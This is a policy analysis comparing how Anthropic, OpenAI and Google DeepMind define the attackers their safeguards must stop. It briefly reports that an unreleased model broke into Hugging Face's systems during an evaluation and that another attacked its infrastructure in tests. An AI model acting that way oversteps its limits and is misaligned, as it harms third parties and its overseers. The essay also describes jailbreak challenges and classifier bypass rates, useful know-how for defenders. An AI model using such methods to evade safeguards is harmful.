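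Testing each safeguard directly is more informative than OpenAI's 2023 method. OpenAI had planned to rerun its capability tests after adding safeguards and see whether the risk score had fallen to Medium. A model that refused every test question would get a low risk score, even if Ben, the hobbyist from the earlier example, could jailbreak it in an afternoon. OpenAI later called this approach "flawed". Direct testing makes the choice of attacker more important, but version 2 gives little detail about that choice beyond the two examples.

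OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version had stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Zach Stein-Perlman disagreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, arguing that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so are not much of a commitment. He is largely right about the text. OpenAI did commit to having an internal group review the evidence, but two reasonable reviewers could approve very different safeguards if one pictured Ana as the attacker and the other pictured a team of professionals.

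Version 2 also covers less of what a thief could do than the 2023 version did. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test models it had fine-tuned for a particular type of misuse. In 2025, it tied this kind of testing to the access it expected attackers to have, and gave fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it planned to release. Someone who stole the weights could also fine-tune them, so a test that assumes only ordinary access could underestimate what they could do with the model.

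### Who might steal the weights

In 2023 OpenAI based its security requirements on who would want the model. Once a risk reached High, the company had to prevent theft by "relevant actors". In a hypothetical scenario about a very persuasive model, OpenAI wrote that these would probably include foreign disinformation groups. In another, about a model soon to reach Critical in cybersecurity, the company had to guard against "all newly relevant actors" but did not identify them. Basing security on who would want the model is sensible, because the better a model is at hacking, the more an intelligence agency will want it. Applied consistently, this principle would probably have required OpenAI to guard against states once a model had Critical cyber abilities.

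That principle does not appear in version 2. OpenAI writes only that its security practices protect against "external and internal adversaries", and lists controls such as encryption, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and approval by several people for changes to critical systems. It aligns these with general standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. An audit against such standards can show that a company runs its security properly, but not which attackers it would stop.

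OpenAI's wording covers more insiders than Anthropic's. Carl, the systems administrator, is plainly an internal adversary, and OpenAI makes no exception for employees who already have access to the weights. However, it does not promise any particular chance of stopping him. In the 2026 document, OpenAI adds that it screens staff and contractors and monitors for unusual activity.

Version 2 does not mention states as attackers. It describes governments as advisers and partners, and military systems as possible targets. Readers cannot tell from the public framework whether OpenAI protects its weights against foreign intelligence agencies or has decided not to. The company's internal threat models may well cover states. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, mentions work on a shared understanding of threat models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit.

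OpenAI barely mentioned states in the 2023 version. It referred to foreign disinformation groups, and it wrote that its Medium cyber level covered help for "low-level (potentially state) actors" such as Russian disinformation groups. Both mentions disappeared when OpenAI dropped the Medium level and moved persuasion out of the framework. OpenAI did not present these changes as a decision about states, and they probably were not one.

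The gap also matters for self-improvement. At the High level, OpenAI requires only its security controls, so theft seems to be the main human threat. The most likely thieves of a model that speeds up AI research are presumably rival developers and states, but OpenAI names neither. Anthropic's 2025 policy at least required security against state-level thieves at its top threshold for AI research.

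### Astra reaches the Critical level

The missing details became urgent on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives strong evidence that Astra can break into hardened systems. In expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that started from a single web page, escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI might still have been able to argue that Astra fell short under the 2023 wording, which required exploits "across all software projects".

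In Version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. Under that version, it was supposed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

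The public still has no general standard for safeguards at the Critical level. OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in some detail and judged that they sufficiently minimised the risk, but they applied to only one model. The halt was also partial. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August, but it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

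OpenAI describes the attackers in these announcements as vaguely as before. It wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent "malicious actors" from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. Read literally, this covers everyone from a lone amateur to a state agency, which would be a very ambitious standard. The test results do not show whether OpenAI meant it literally. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and classifiers and monitoring back up the refusals, but the figure does not show how skilled or patient an attacker the tests simulated.

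According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This could help against state hackers if OpenAI recognises them, but neither announcement explains how OpenAI decides whom to flag.

Much of the new work concerned attacks by the model itself. That summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. The promised rewrite is meant to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, but OpenAI has not said that it will define human attackers more precisely.

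### Who gets the strongest cyber abilities

OpenAI now relies heavily on restricting access to guard against human attackers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to organisations in a program called Daybreak Access, then to paying customers and outside developers. The general release allowed defensive tasks such as secure code review but blocked users from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI reserved advanced cyber work for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to defenders through another program, Daybreak Blue.

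OpenAI was similarly selective in November with *GPT-6 Cyber*, a version of Astra trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that only selected customers in a third program, Daybreak Red, could use it at first, with the program's other customers to follow. GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Restricting such a model also keeps it from defenders outside the programs who could use it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses.

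When OpenAI restricts access to its strongest model, a hobbyist with a clever jailbreak may never reach it, so the attackers who matter most are those who can pass as an approved customer or take over one's account. Version 2 suggests identity checks, limits on use, and gradual release to wider groups with careful monitoring. These should stop most individuals, and perhaps many criminal groups. A well-funded attacker could get around them by stealing a customer's credentials, recruiting one of its employees or setting up a convincing security firm. OpenAI has not said which of these attackers its vetting should be able to stop.

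## Which attackers do Google DeepMind's safeguards target, and how do the three companies compare?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes attackers mainly by their resources, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI usually start with the attackers' training. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. It calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". For each misuse level, the table quotes the description of the actor a model would help, if there is one.

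| Version | Biological or CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "a non-expert" (known biological threats); "an expert (i.e. PhD or above)" (novel ones) | "an amateur" (sophisticated attacks); no actor (automated attacks on weakly defended targets) | Not covered |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "a low-resourced actor" | No actor | Not covered |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | No actor | No actor |
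| 3.1, April 2026 | "low to medium resourced actors" | No actor | No actor |

### From amateurs to "low to medium resourced actors"

The biology levels in version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* resembled OpenAI's. A model reached one level if it significantly helped a non-expert develop a known threat, and the other if it helped an expert develop a new one. Google thought that "malicious amateurs" lacked the knowledge to develop many biological weapons, and that a language model could supply it.

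Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) has a single level for all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if its help with scientific protocols substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 2.0 added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Google had listed in 2024 only as candidates for later inclusion.

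The switch from skill to resources changed which attackers the levels cover. An unemployed virologist with a doctorate and $5,000 in savings, for example, was an expert under version 1.0, so a model that helped only people like her make a known pathogen crossed neither level. Under version 2.0 she was low-resourced, so a model that gave the same help could cross a level. A rich businessman with no scientific training was a non-expert under version 1.0, but he was clearly not low-resourced under version 2.0.

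Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) widened the label to "low to medium resourced actors". It does not explain the change, and it does not define "low" or "medium", which makes the label hard to test. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says only that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment.

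Google's reasoning about theft gives the best clue to the upper limit of "medium". Google writes that these actors are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's OC3 class, which has budgets of up to $1 million, so "medium" seems to end somewhere below that. This is only a clue, because a group could spend heavily on biology and still be bad at hacking. The weapons program of a small, poor state might also count as medium-resourced, and Google does not rule it out.

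A wider group of actors does not necessarily make the level easier to reach, because Google also changed the rest of the definition. The uplift must now produce "additional expected harm at severe scale" in Google's "reference scenarios". Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is and how bad it would be. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent. Whether that is enough to reach the level depends on how many such groups would try and on what counts as severe. The framework gives neither figure and does not list the scenarios.

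Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower "tracked capability level" for CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that the two CBRN levels are very similar apart from the amount of harm, so Google now considers smaller attacks by the same kinds of attackers.

### No named attacker for cyberattacks or manipulation

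In 2024 Google worried about amateurs who could use a model to disrupt national infrastructure. Less than nine months later, in version 2.0 of its framework, it dropped the reference to amateurs and used cost as the criterion instead. A model reached the higher cyber level if it made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper than they were with the AI tools of 2024. Google explained that such a model could help "fairly well-resourced threat actors" attack governments, critical businesses and infrastructure more often. It had apparently shifted its focus from beginners to established groups.

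Google dropped the tenfold test in version 3.0. The single remaining cyber level requires enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Google no longer describes the attackers, even in its explanation. It also now measures uplift against a world without generative AI, which should make the level easier to reach because help that AI tools already gave in 2024 now counts.

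Google added harmful manipulation in the same version, a few months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. The level covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in "identified high stakes contexts". Google doesn't name an attacker, who could be a fraudster, a political campaign or a foreign government. It calls the level exploratory and says its research is at an early stage, which may explain the omission.

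### How Google decides that deployment safeguards are good enough

When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google prepares a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument" that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Staff build safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, account bans and identity checks, test them with automated evaluations and red-teaming, and then assess how much risk remains. An internal body must accept that assessment before Google releases the model externally. In version 2.0 Google named some internal review bodies, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, but it now refers only to "the appropriate governance function". A model that reaches only a tracked level needs the risk assessment but no safety case.

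Google does not say which attacker the safety case must assume. It suggests that a case could rest on test results implying that "threat actors are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards". This is a better standard than the example in version 3.0, where safeguards only had to reduce the risk substantially, but it leaves "threat actors" undefined. For CBRN weapons, a reviewer might assume the low to medium resourced actors in the capability level, but that would leave out Ben, who posts his jailbreaks for others to use. For cyberattacks, the capability level does not specify an actor.

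Some of the other factors Google may consider can justify weaker safeguards. A small private release reasonably needs less protection than a public one. Google may also accept weaker safeguards if people have rarely tried to misuse models at that level. Recorded misuse is a fair guide to the risk from careless novices, whom monitoring tends to catch, but skilled attackers who avoid detection will not be counted.

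Google also reasons that releasing a model is less likely to add much risk if another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. The framework therefore uses two baselines. Google compares a model's abilities with a world without generative AI, but it judges the safeguards partly by what competitors have already released. This is a fair way to think about marginal risk, but it means the attackers Google's safeguards have to stop may depend on the least careful competitor, since there is little point in stopping someone who can easily use another company's model.

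Google's 2024 plans were stricter in one respect. They described several levels of deployment safeguards. At one level, Google would set a robustness target and aim to keep incidents below a number fixed in advance. At the highest level, it wanted to be very confident that nobody could reach the dangerous capability at all, so it would not have needed to describe the attacker. Google admitted that achieving this was an open research problem. In version 2.0, it replaced these levels with the safety-case process.

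### Whom the security levels should stop

Google's first framework had its own security scale, which Google matched roughly to levels 3 to 5 in an earlier RAND working paper. At the highest level, even "well-funded adversaries" would find it difficult to discover and exploit weaknesses. But Google had not yet decided which models needed which level.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind adopted RAND's scale and recommended SL2 for models that reached its CBRN and cyber levels. SL2 is meant to protect against OC2 attackers, such as a lone professional hacker. Google follows RAND's goals for each level but not the concrete measures RAND lists. It also says its actual security may commonly exceed the recommendations, so SL2 is probably a poor description of how well Google protects its models.

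Google's reason for choosing SL2 for CBRN weapons is weak. Google accepts that a leak of the weights could be highly damaging, but argues that the actors who would gain most from one are unlikely to be able to steal them. This assumes that those actors would have to steal the weights themselves. A criminal gang with no interest in biology could steal the weights to sell them, as Carl did in the earlier example.

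Version 3.1 partly fixes this with "Security Level 2+", which Google recommends for all three kinds of misuse. It adds measures to SL2, such as a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks and round-the-clock incident response, to protect against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google also suggests that its red-teamers imitate "Advanced Persistent Threat" groups, a term security specialists mostly use for state-backed hackers. This red-teaming may well make state attacks harder, but in its list of changes Google describes the new level as protection against non-state actors and insiders.

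These are largely the people in RAND's OC3 class. Yet Google kept its old explanation that the actors who gain from a CBRN model are unlikely to steal it at the OC3 level. That explanation supports SL2 but not the additions.

The new level is still weaker than Google's level 3, which may include preventing anyone from accessing the weights alone. Under level 2+, Carl would face background checks and colleagues watching for insider threats, but a second person might not have to approve his access. Anthropic already described such an approval requirement when it activated ASL-3. However, Anthropic excluded employees with standing access from its scope, and Google does not. Google considers its normal background checks and access restrictions sufficient for employees who might misuse a model internally without stealing it.

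Google recommends stronger security for models that speed up AI research. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can do the work of any AI research team at Google for about the same cost. RAND's SL4 should stop OC4 attackers, who include many foreign intelligence agencies. This is the only place where Google recommends security at a level meant for state attackers, although it does not mention states there. It worries about an actor "with adequate computational resources" who could use the model to build much more powerful ones. Ana and most criminals lack those resources, so rival companies and states are the obvious candidates.

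All of these levels are recommendations, and Google can accept weaker security. It may judge that level adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### What Google says about states

Google mentions states as attackers only once in the current framework, when it explains the cyber level. It writes that models able to greatly help with cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". But it expects automated cyber-defence and changes in society to limit the damage after a theft, so it thinks higher security is probably not worth the "costs to innovation".

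Anthropic reasoned differently in 2025. It excluded states because it expected them to gain little from the model, while Google accepts that they may well want its model and argues that society could cope if they got it. Google's argument has some force, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit, and they can start before any theft. But people can only respond to a theft they know about. A state that copied the weights would have every reason to keep that secret, so potential targets such as hospitals might not know they needed to adapt.

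A thief also gets the whole model, not just its cyber abilities. Google says in its explanation of the CBRN level that defences against some CBRN threats are difficult to build. If a model reached both the cyber and CBRN levels, optimism about cyber-defence would not justify weaker security for its weights.

Google gives no similar explanation for deployment safeguards. A state-backed hacker using Gemini through an ordinary account is presumably a "threat actor", and Google's threat-intelligence reports cover such users, but the framework does not specify how well the safeguards should hold against them.

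### Does security help only if everyone adopts it?

Google has another reason for restraint, which applies to every kind of attacker. It writes that its security recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes this as a "collective-action problem", in which one company's security loses much of its value to society if other companies stay exposed. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google also warned that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones, but it removed the warning in version 3.0.

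The basic point is right, since a thief who wants any capable model will go for the easiest one to steal. But "only effective" is too strong. Suppose three companies have equally good models and a state has a 20 percent chance of stealing each, independently of the others. It has about a 49 percent chance of getting at least one. If one company made theft impossible and the others changed nothing, the chance would fall to 36 percent. The benefit would shrink if the state then put more effort into the remaining two, but it would probably not disappear.

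The argument also depends on the models being interchangeable. When one company is well ahead, a thief who wants the best model can only steal it from that company, so its security matters a great deal whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's current policy accounts for this better, at least for AI research, because it commits the company to do more when no competitor is close.

### How the labels work in practice

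The AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, records that Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro not to have crossed the CBRN level, which at the time concerned low-resourced actors. Google found that the model gave detailed technical knowledge about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but that no Gemini model consistently or completely got users through the key bottlenecks. (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for this level in August 2025.) The tests listed in the database are sets of questions, including a benchmark of biology research skills. They measure what the model knows and don't take the user's budget into account. Google must have considered the actor's resources afterwards, when experts judged what the scores meant.

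The label became vaguer in the November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, where Google DeepMind wrote of the extra harm that might follow if the model helped "a relevant threat actor" in a particular scenario. The actor may therefore change from one scenario to the next, which is reasonable if Google defines each scenario carefully. For cyberattacks, Google asked how far the model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks when built into a larger AI system. A lower cost helps a criminal group carry out attacks it could not previously afford. It may matter less to a state that already has the money, though such a state could run more attacks on the same budget.

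Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to give itself time to prepare. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

Google's newer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) goes into much more detail, with separate threat models for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google assessed Argon's abilities in all three areas, but the report's sections on jailbreak resistance cover only cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm. This suggests that Google was most concerned about attackers in those areas. Google also found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although models were automating parts of it. Substantial acceleration would call for level 3 security.

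Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model would first go to trusted cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program. Google's program relies on vetting as much as OpenAI's restricted programs do, and perhaps more, because an impostor who got into it would not need a jailbreak.

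Four weeks later, Google introduced a stronger model, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes as the company's best yet, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Google has therefore advanced quickly in cybersecurity, where its framework no longer describes the attacker.

### The three companies side by side

The companies agree most about biology. The Frontier Model Forum sees an "emerging consensus" on a threshold for models that give non-experts uplift, though Google's 2024 wording fit this description better than its current wording does. A model that helped only experts like the unemployed virologist make a known pathogen would not cross OpenAI's or Anthropic's weapons thresholds, but it might cross Google's current one, because she has few resources.

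The three companies differ much more about theft. Anthropic is the most explicit about which attackers it excludes, which makes its security standard the easiest to criticise. OpenAI excludes no attackers, but it also doesn't say how capable a thief its controls should stop, so the lack of exclusions isn't evidence of stronger protection. Google is somewhere in between, because it recommends a level of security for each threshold but leaves considerable freedom to depart from it.

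| Company and current version | Who gains uplift | Whom deployment safeguards must stop | Whom security must stop | Who is expressly excluded | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds; well-resourced teams that lack a scarce expert | In its own plans, at least the "sophisticated non-state attackers" of ASL-3; state-backed users appear only in the industry recommendations | In its own plans, at least the thieves covered by ASL-3; the industry recommendation is roughly SL4 at the higher thresholds | Under ASL-3: states that target the company, about ten groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have access to the weights or work for a state | States and similar groups would gain little from the model; few insiders have access; for the industry recommendations, one company cannot contain the risk alone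 |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | "Novice" actors; experts who develop novel threats; "small organizations" for cyberattacks | Malicious users, with "professional hackers" and "terrorists" as examples | "External and internal adversaries" | Nobody | None |
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "Low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN weapons; nobody named for cyberattacks or manipulation | "Threat actors", with no further description | For misuse, SL2 attackers plus insiders and well-resourced non-state actors; for AI research, SL3 or SL4 attackers | Nobody, but the security level for misuse stops short of states | Cyber-defence and society can adapt; stronger security slows innovation; it helps little unless the whole field adopts it |

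## Who was the feared attacker when the companies first treated models as a biological risk in 2025?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards because it might help somebody make a biological weapon. None had established that its model was dangerous enough to need them, and all three called the decision a precaution. They were mainly worried about people with little training or little money.

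### Claude Opus 4 and the "novice terrorist"

Anthropic acted first, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May. Its policy required ASL-3 safeguards unless a model was clearly below the CBRN-3 threshold, so most of the tests aimed to show that Opus 4 was below it. In the system card, the report of test results published with a model, Anthropic wrote that it "could not conclusively rule out" that Opus 4 had the abilities described by the threshold.

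The threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as science graduates, but Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, spoke of "a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh". McVeigh killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995. He had no science degree, so he is an imperfect example, but he illustrates Kaplan's concern about scale. Kaplan said most terrorists might manage to kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID killed millions.

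The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25 percent on average and the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

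Anthropic's analysis put the limit for acceptable risk at 2.8 times, so Opus 4 technically passed. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out unacceptable risk, which was sensible because each average had a margin of 13 points either way. It had also set five times as the level at which the model would clearly add significant risk, but no model could have reached that level in this trial because, with a baseline of 25 percent, it would have required a score of 125 percent.

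The other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.72 on one long virology task and 0.83 on another, just above the 0.8 that Anthropic would take as a sign that the model had crossed the threshold. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's warning level of 27. Deloitte's biosecurity staff found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it also made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers said Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

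Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had got from such tests to its decision, and whether the tests measure what an amateur could actually do. Anthropic had doubts too. It didn't know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, or how much a better plan on paper raises the chance of making a weapon. Every participant in the trial, including those who used Claude, made at least one critical mistake. The results justify caution about novices, but they don't show that a novice could have built a weapon with Opus 4.

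Anthropic was much more confident that states would gain little from the model, which was its reason for leaving them out of the ASL-3 security standard. For Opus 4, the testing behind this was fairly thin:

- One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model for two days and found it about as capable as its predecessor.
- Opus 4 answered a set of "creative biology" questions that had no pass mark, and Anthropic did not treat the scores as strong evidence.
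- On six computational biology tasks, the model was clearly below the level of concern on four.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was far from the threshold for state programs, though it described its work on that threat model as preliminary. The conclusion may well have been right, but Perrigo reported that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to theft by states. If the tests had missed something, Anthropic could not have relied on its security to keep a state from stealing the model.

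### Dozens of questions over weeks or months

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the feared attacker in the most detail. Anthropic interpreted its policy on withstanding persistent misuse to mean that it should identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and put significant obstacles in their way. It acknowledged that a stricter reading would require blocking every path to harm, but thought the downsides would be out of proportion to the benefits.

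Anthropic had in mind a non-expert who works on a weapon for weeks or months and asks the model dozens of questions. Making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails, so a beginner would keep coming back for help. Anthropic reached this view after consulting Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and a workshop of experts convened by the Frontier Model Forum.

Such an attacker needs a universal jailbreak that does not make the model's answers much worse. Anthropic designed its safeguards mainly to keep these "highly effective" jailbreaks rare.

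Anthropic provisionally left out threats that do not involve weeks or months of contact with the model. It admitted that this might be wrong, because a novice could perhaps get a good plan from the model quickly and then carry it out alone. Anthropic had no confident view of how likely that was. Its classifiers are still meant to block short exchanges about weapons, but the company says it is less sure they will succeed.

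The uplift trial gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Participants had at most two days, yet those who used Opus 4 scored more than twice as high as the control group, so a novice may get a good part of the model's help early on. In Anthropic's favour, all the participants made critical mistakes, and someone following a flawed plan would probably need more advice once the experiments began to fail.

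### The stranger who publishes a jailbreak

Anthropic considered seven ways the attacker might get help. The table shows who would defeat the safeguard in each case and why Anthropic thought the threat was limited.

| How the attacker gets help | Who defeats the safeguard | Why Anthropic expected this to be rare |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | A stranger who publishes it | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic expects to notice and fix them quickly |
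| Finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it private | The attacker | The attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and hobbyists did |
| Gets a private jailbreak from somebody else | The person who found it | Everybody who has it would have to keep it from Anthropic, and buying it could expose the attacker |
| Abuses a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers | The attacker | Anthropic vets these customers, monitors their use and watches for leaked credentials |
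| Steals the weights for private use | The attacker | Security controls make theft very hard for most people |
| Uses stolen weights that a thief has made widely available | The thief | Theft is hard, and Anthropic would probably notice the copies and try to shut them down |
| Asks questions that look harmless | The attacker | The classifiers are meant to catch this |

Anthropic considers the published jailbreak by far the most important case. When it made its ASL-3 commitment, universal jailbreaks were easy to find and almost anyone could use them. The earlier example of Ben and Ana describes this case, in which a skilled stranger publishes the method, perhaps for fun, and may never learn which novice used it.

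Anthropic therefore aims much of its plan at people like Ben. It offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it calculated as $520 an hour if a skilled person needs 50 hours to find a good one. The money gives Ben a reason to report his discovery rather than post it. Anthropic also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets in case he posts or sells it anyway.

Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations and train the classifier to block them. In one experiment, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to about 0.5 percent. Building and checking a new classifier took a few hours, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic warned that some new attacks might get around this method altogether and require a different kind of defence.

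With these measures in place, Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or roughly 9 to 18 days over a three-month project. The novice could easily ask dozens of questions in that time, but he can't choose the days. If an experiment fails while no jailbreak works, he has to wait or guess, which is why the assumption about weeks or months matters so much.

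The figure was a forecast. Anthropic promised to consider more costly measures if public jailbreaks turned out to be much more common.

Private jailbreaks are harder to deal with because Anthropic can only fix the ones it knows about. It relied on other people soon finding the same method and reporting or publishing it. That is reasonable against a lone amateur, who is unlikely to find a method that hundreds of bounty hunters miss. A large, patient team that never publishes anything would be more likely to find one.

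### Four people out of 339

Anthropic had held a public challenge to find out how hard universal jailbreaks were to discover. Participants tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told them how complete the model's answers were. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguard on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. After getting seven answers, they needed at least three more hours for the last one.

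Anthropic's 50-hour average covers only four winning entries with different achievements, so it isn't quite the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says that only one entry used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Those two entries also show that a patient person can sometimes succeed without a universal jailbreak.

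In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. On one question, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. An attacker at home has no grader, and a novice might not know that an answer was incomplete or wrong.

In other ways the challenge may have been harder. Anthropic ran it on an earlier classifier trained to block questions about chemical weapons, whereas the one released with Opus 4 covered biology. The released classifier was also smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent questions, and the company warned that this might make it easier to beat. In an automated test, though, the new system stopped 98.3 percent of a set of attacks from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1 percent for a previous version that had survived thousands of hours of red-teaming. But a fixed set of old attacks can't show how well people would do with new attacks adapted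 to the classifier.

The challenge measured skilled people's ability to break the safeguard. Anthropic also ran a small trial of a situation much closer to its main fear, in which a novice gets a jailbreak from an expert. It recruited 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no experience in biology, and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them.

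The group with the jailbreak did not do measurably better than the group with only the internet, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems at the start. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both, which suggests that the jailbreak made the model's answers much less useful. However, groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the jailbroken model. Anthropic also tested only one jailbreak and said that the result should not be assumed to apply to others.

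### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and work through long tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first OpenAI product classified as High for biological risk.

OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High capability because earlier models had already been "on the cusp". OpenAI wanted to avoid passing the threshold unnoticed through a series of small improvements, since none may seem important enough on its own to cross it.

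OpenAI was unsure because the test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent was better than earlier models at fixing errors in laboratory protocols, but it scored below the typical expert. It was no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, whereas OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.

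Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version without safeguards. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Less experienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could waste months of even a semi-experienced person's work. The experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice, similar to the attacker Anthropic feared.

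OpenAI described two main pathways to biological harm. In the first, which is the High threshold in its framework, the model helps novices acquire or create known biological threats and use them. In the second, the model helps experts create, modify and use known threats. OpenAI says it addressed this danger before release too.

With the expert pathway, OpenAI went further than its framework, which has no threshold for a model that only helps experts make known weapons.

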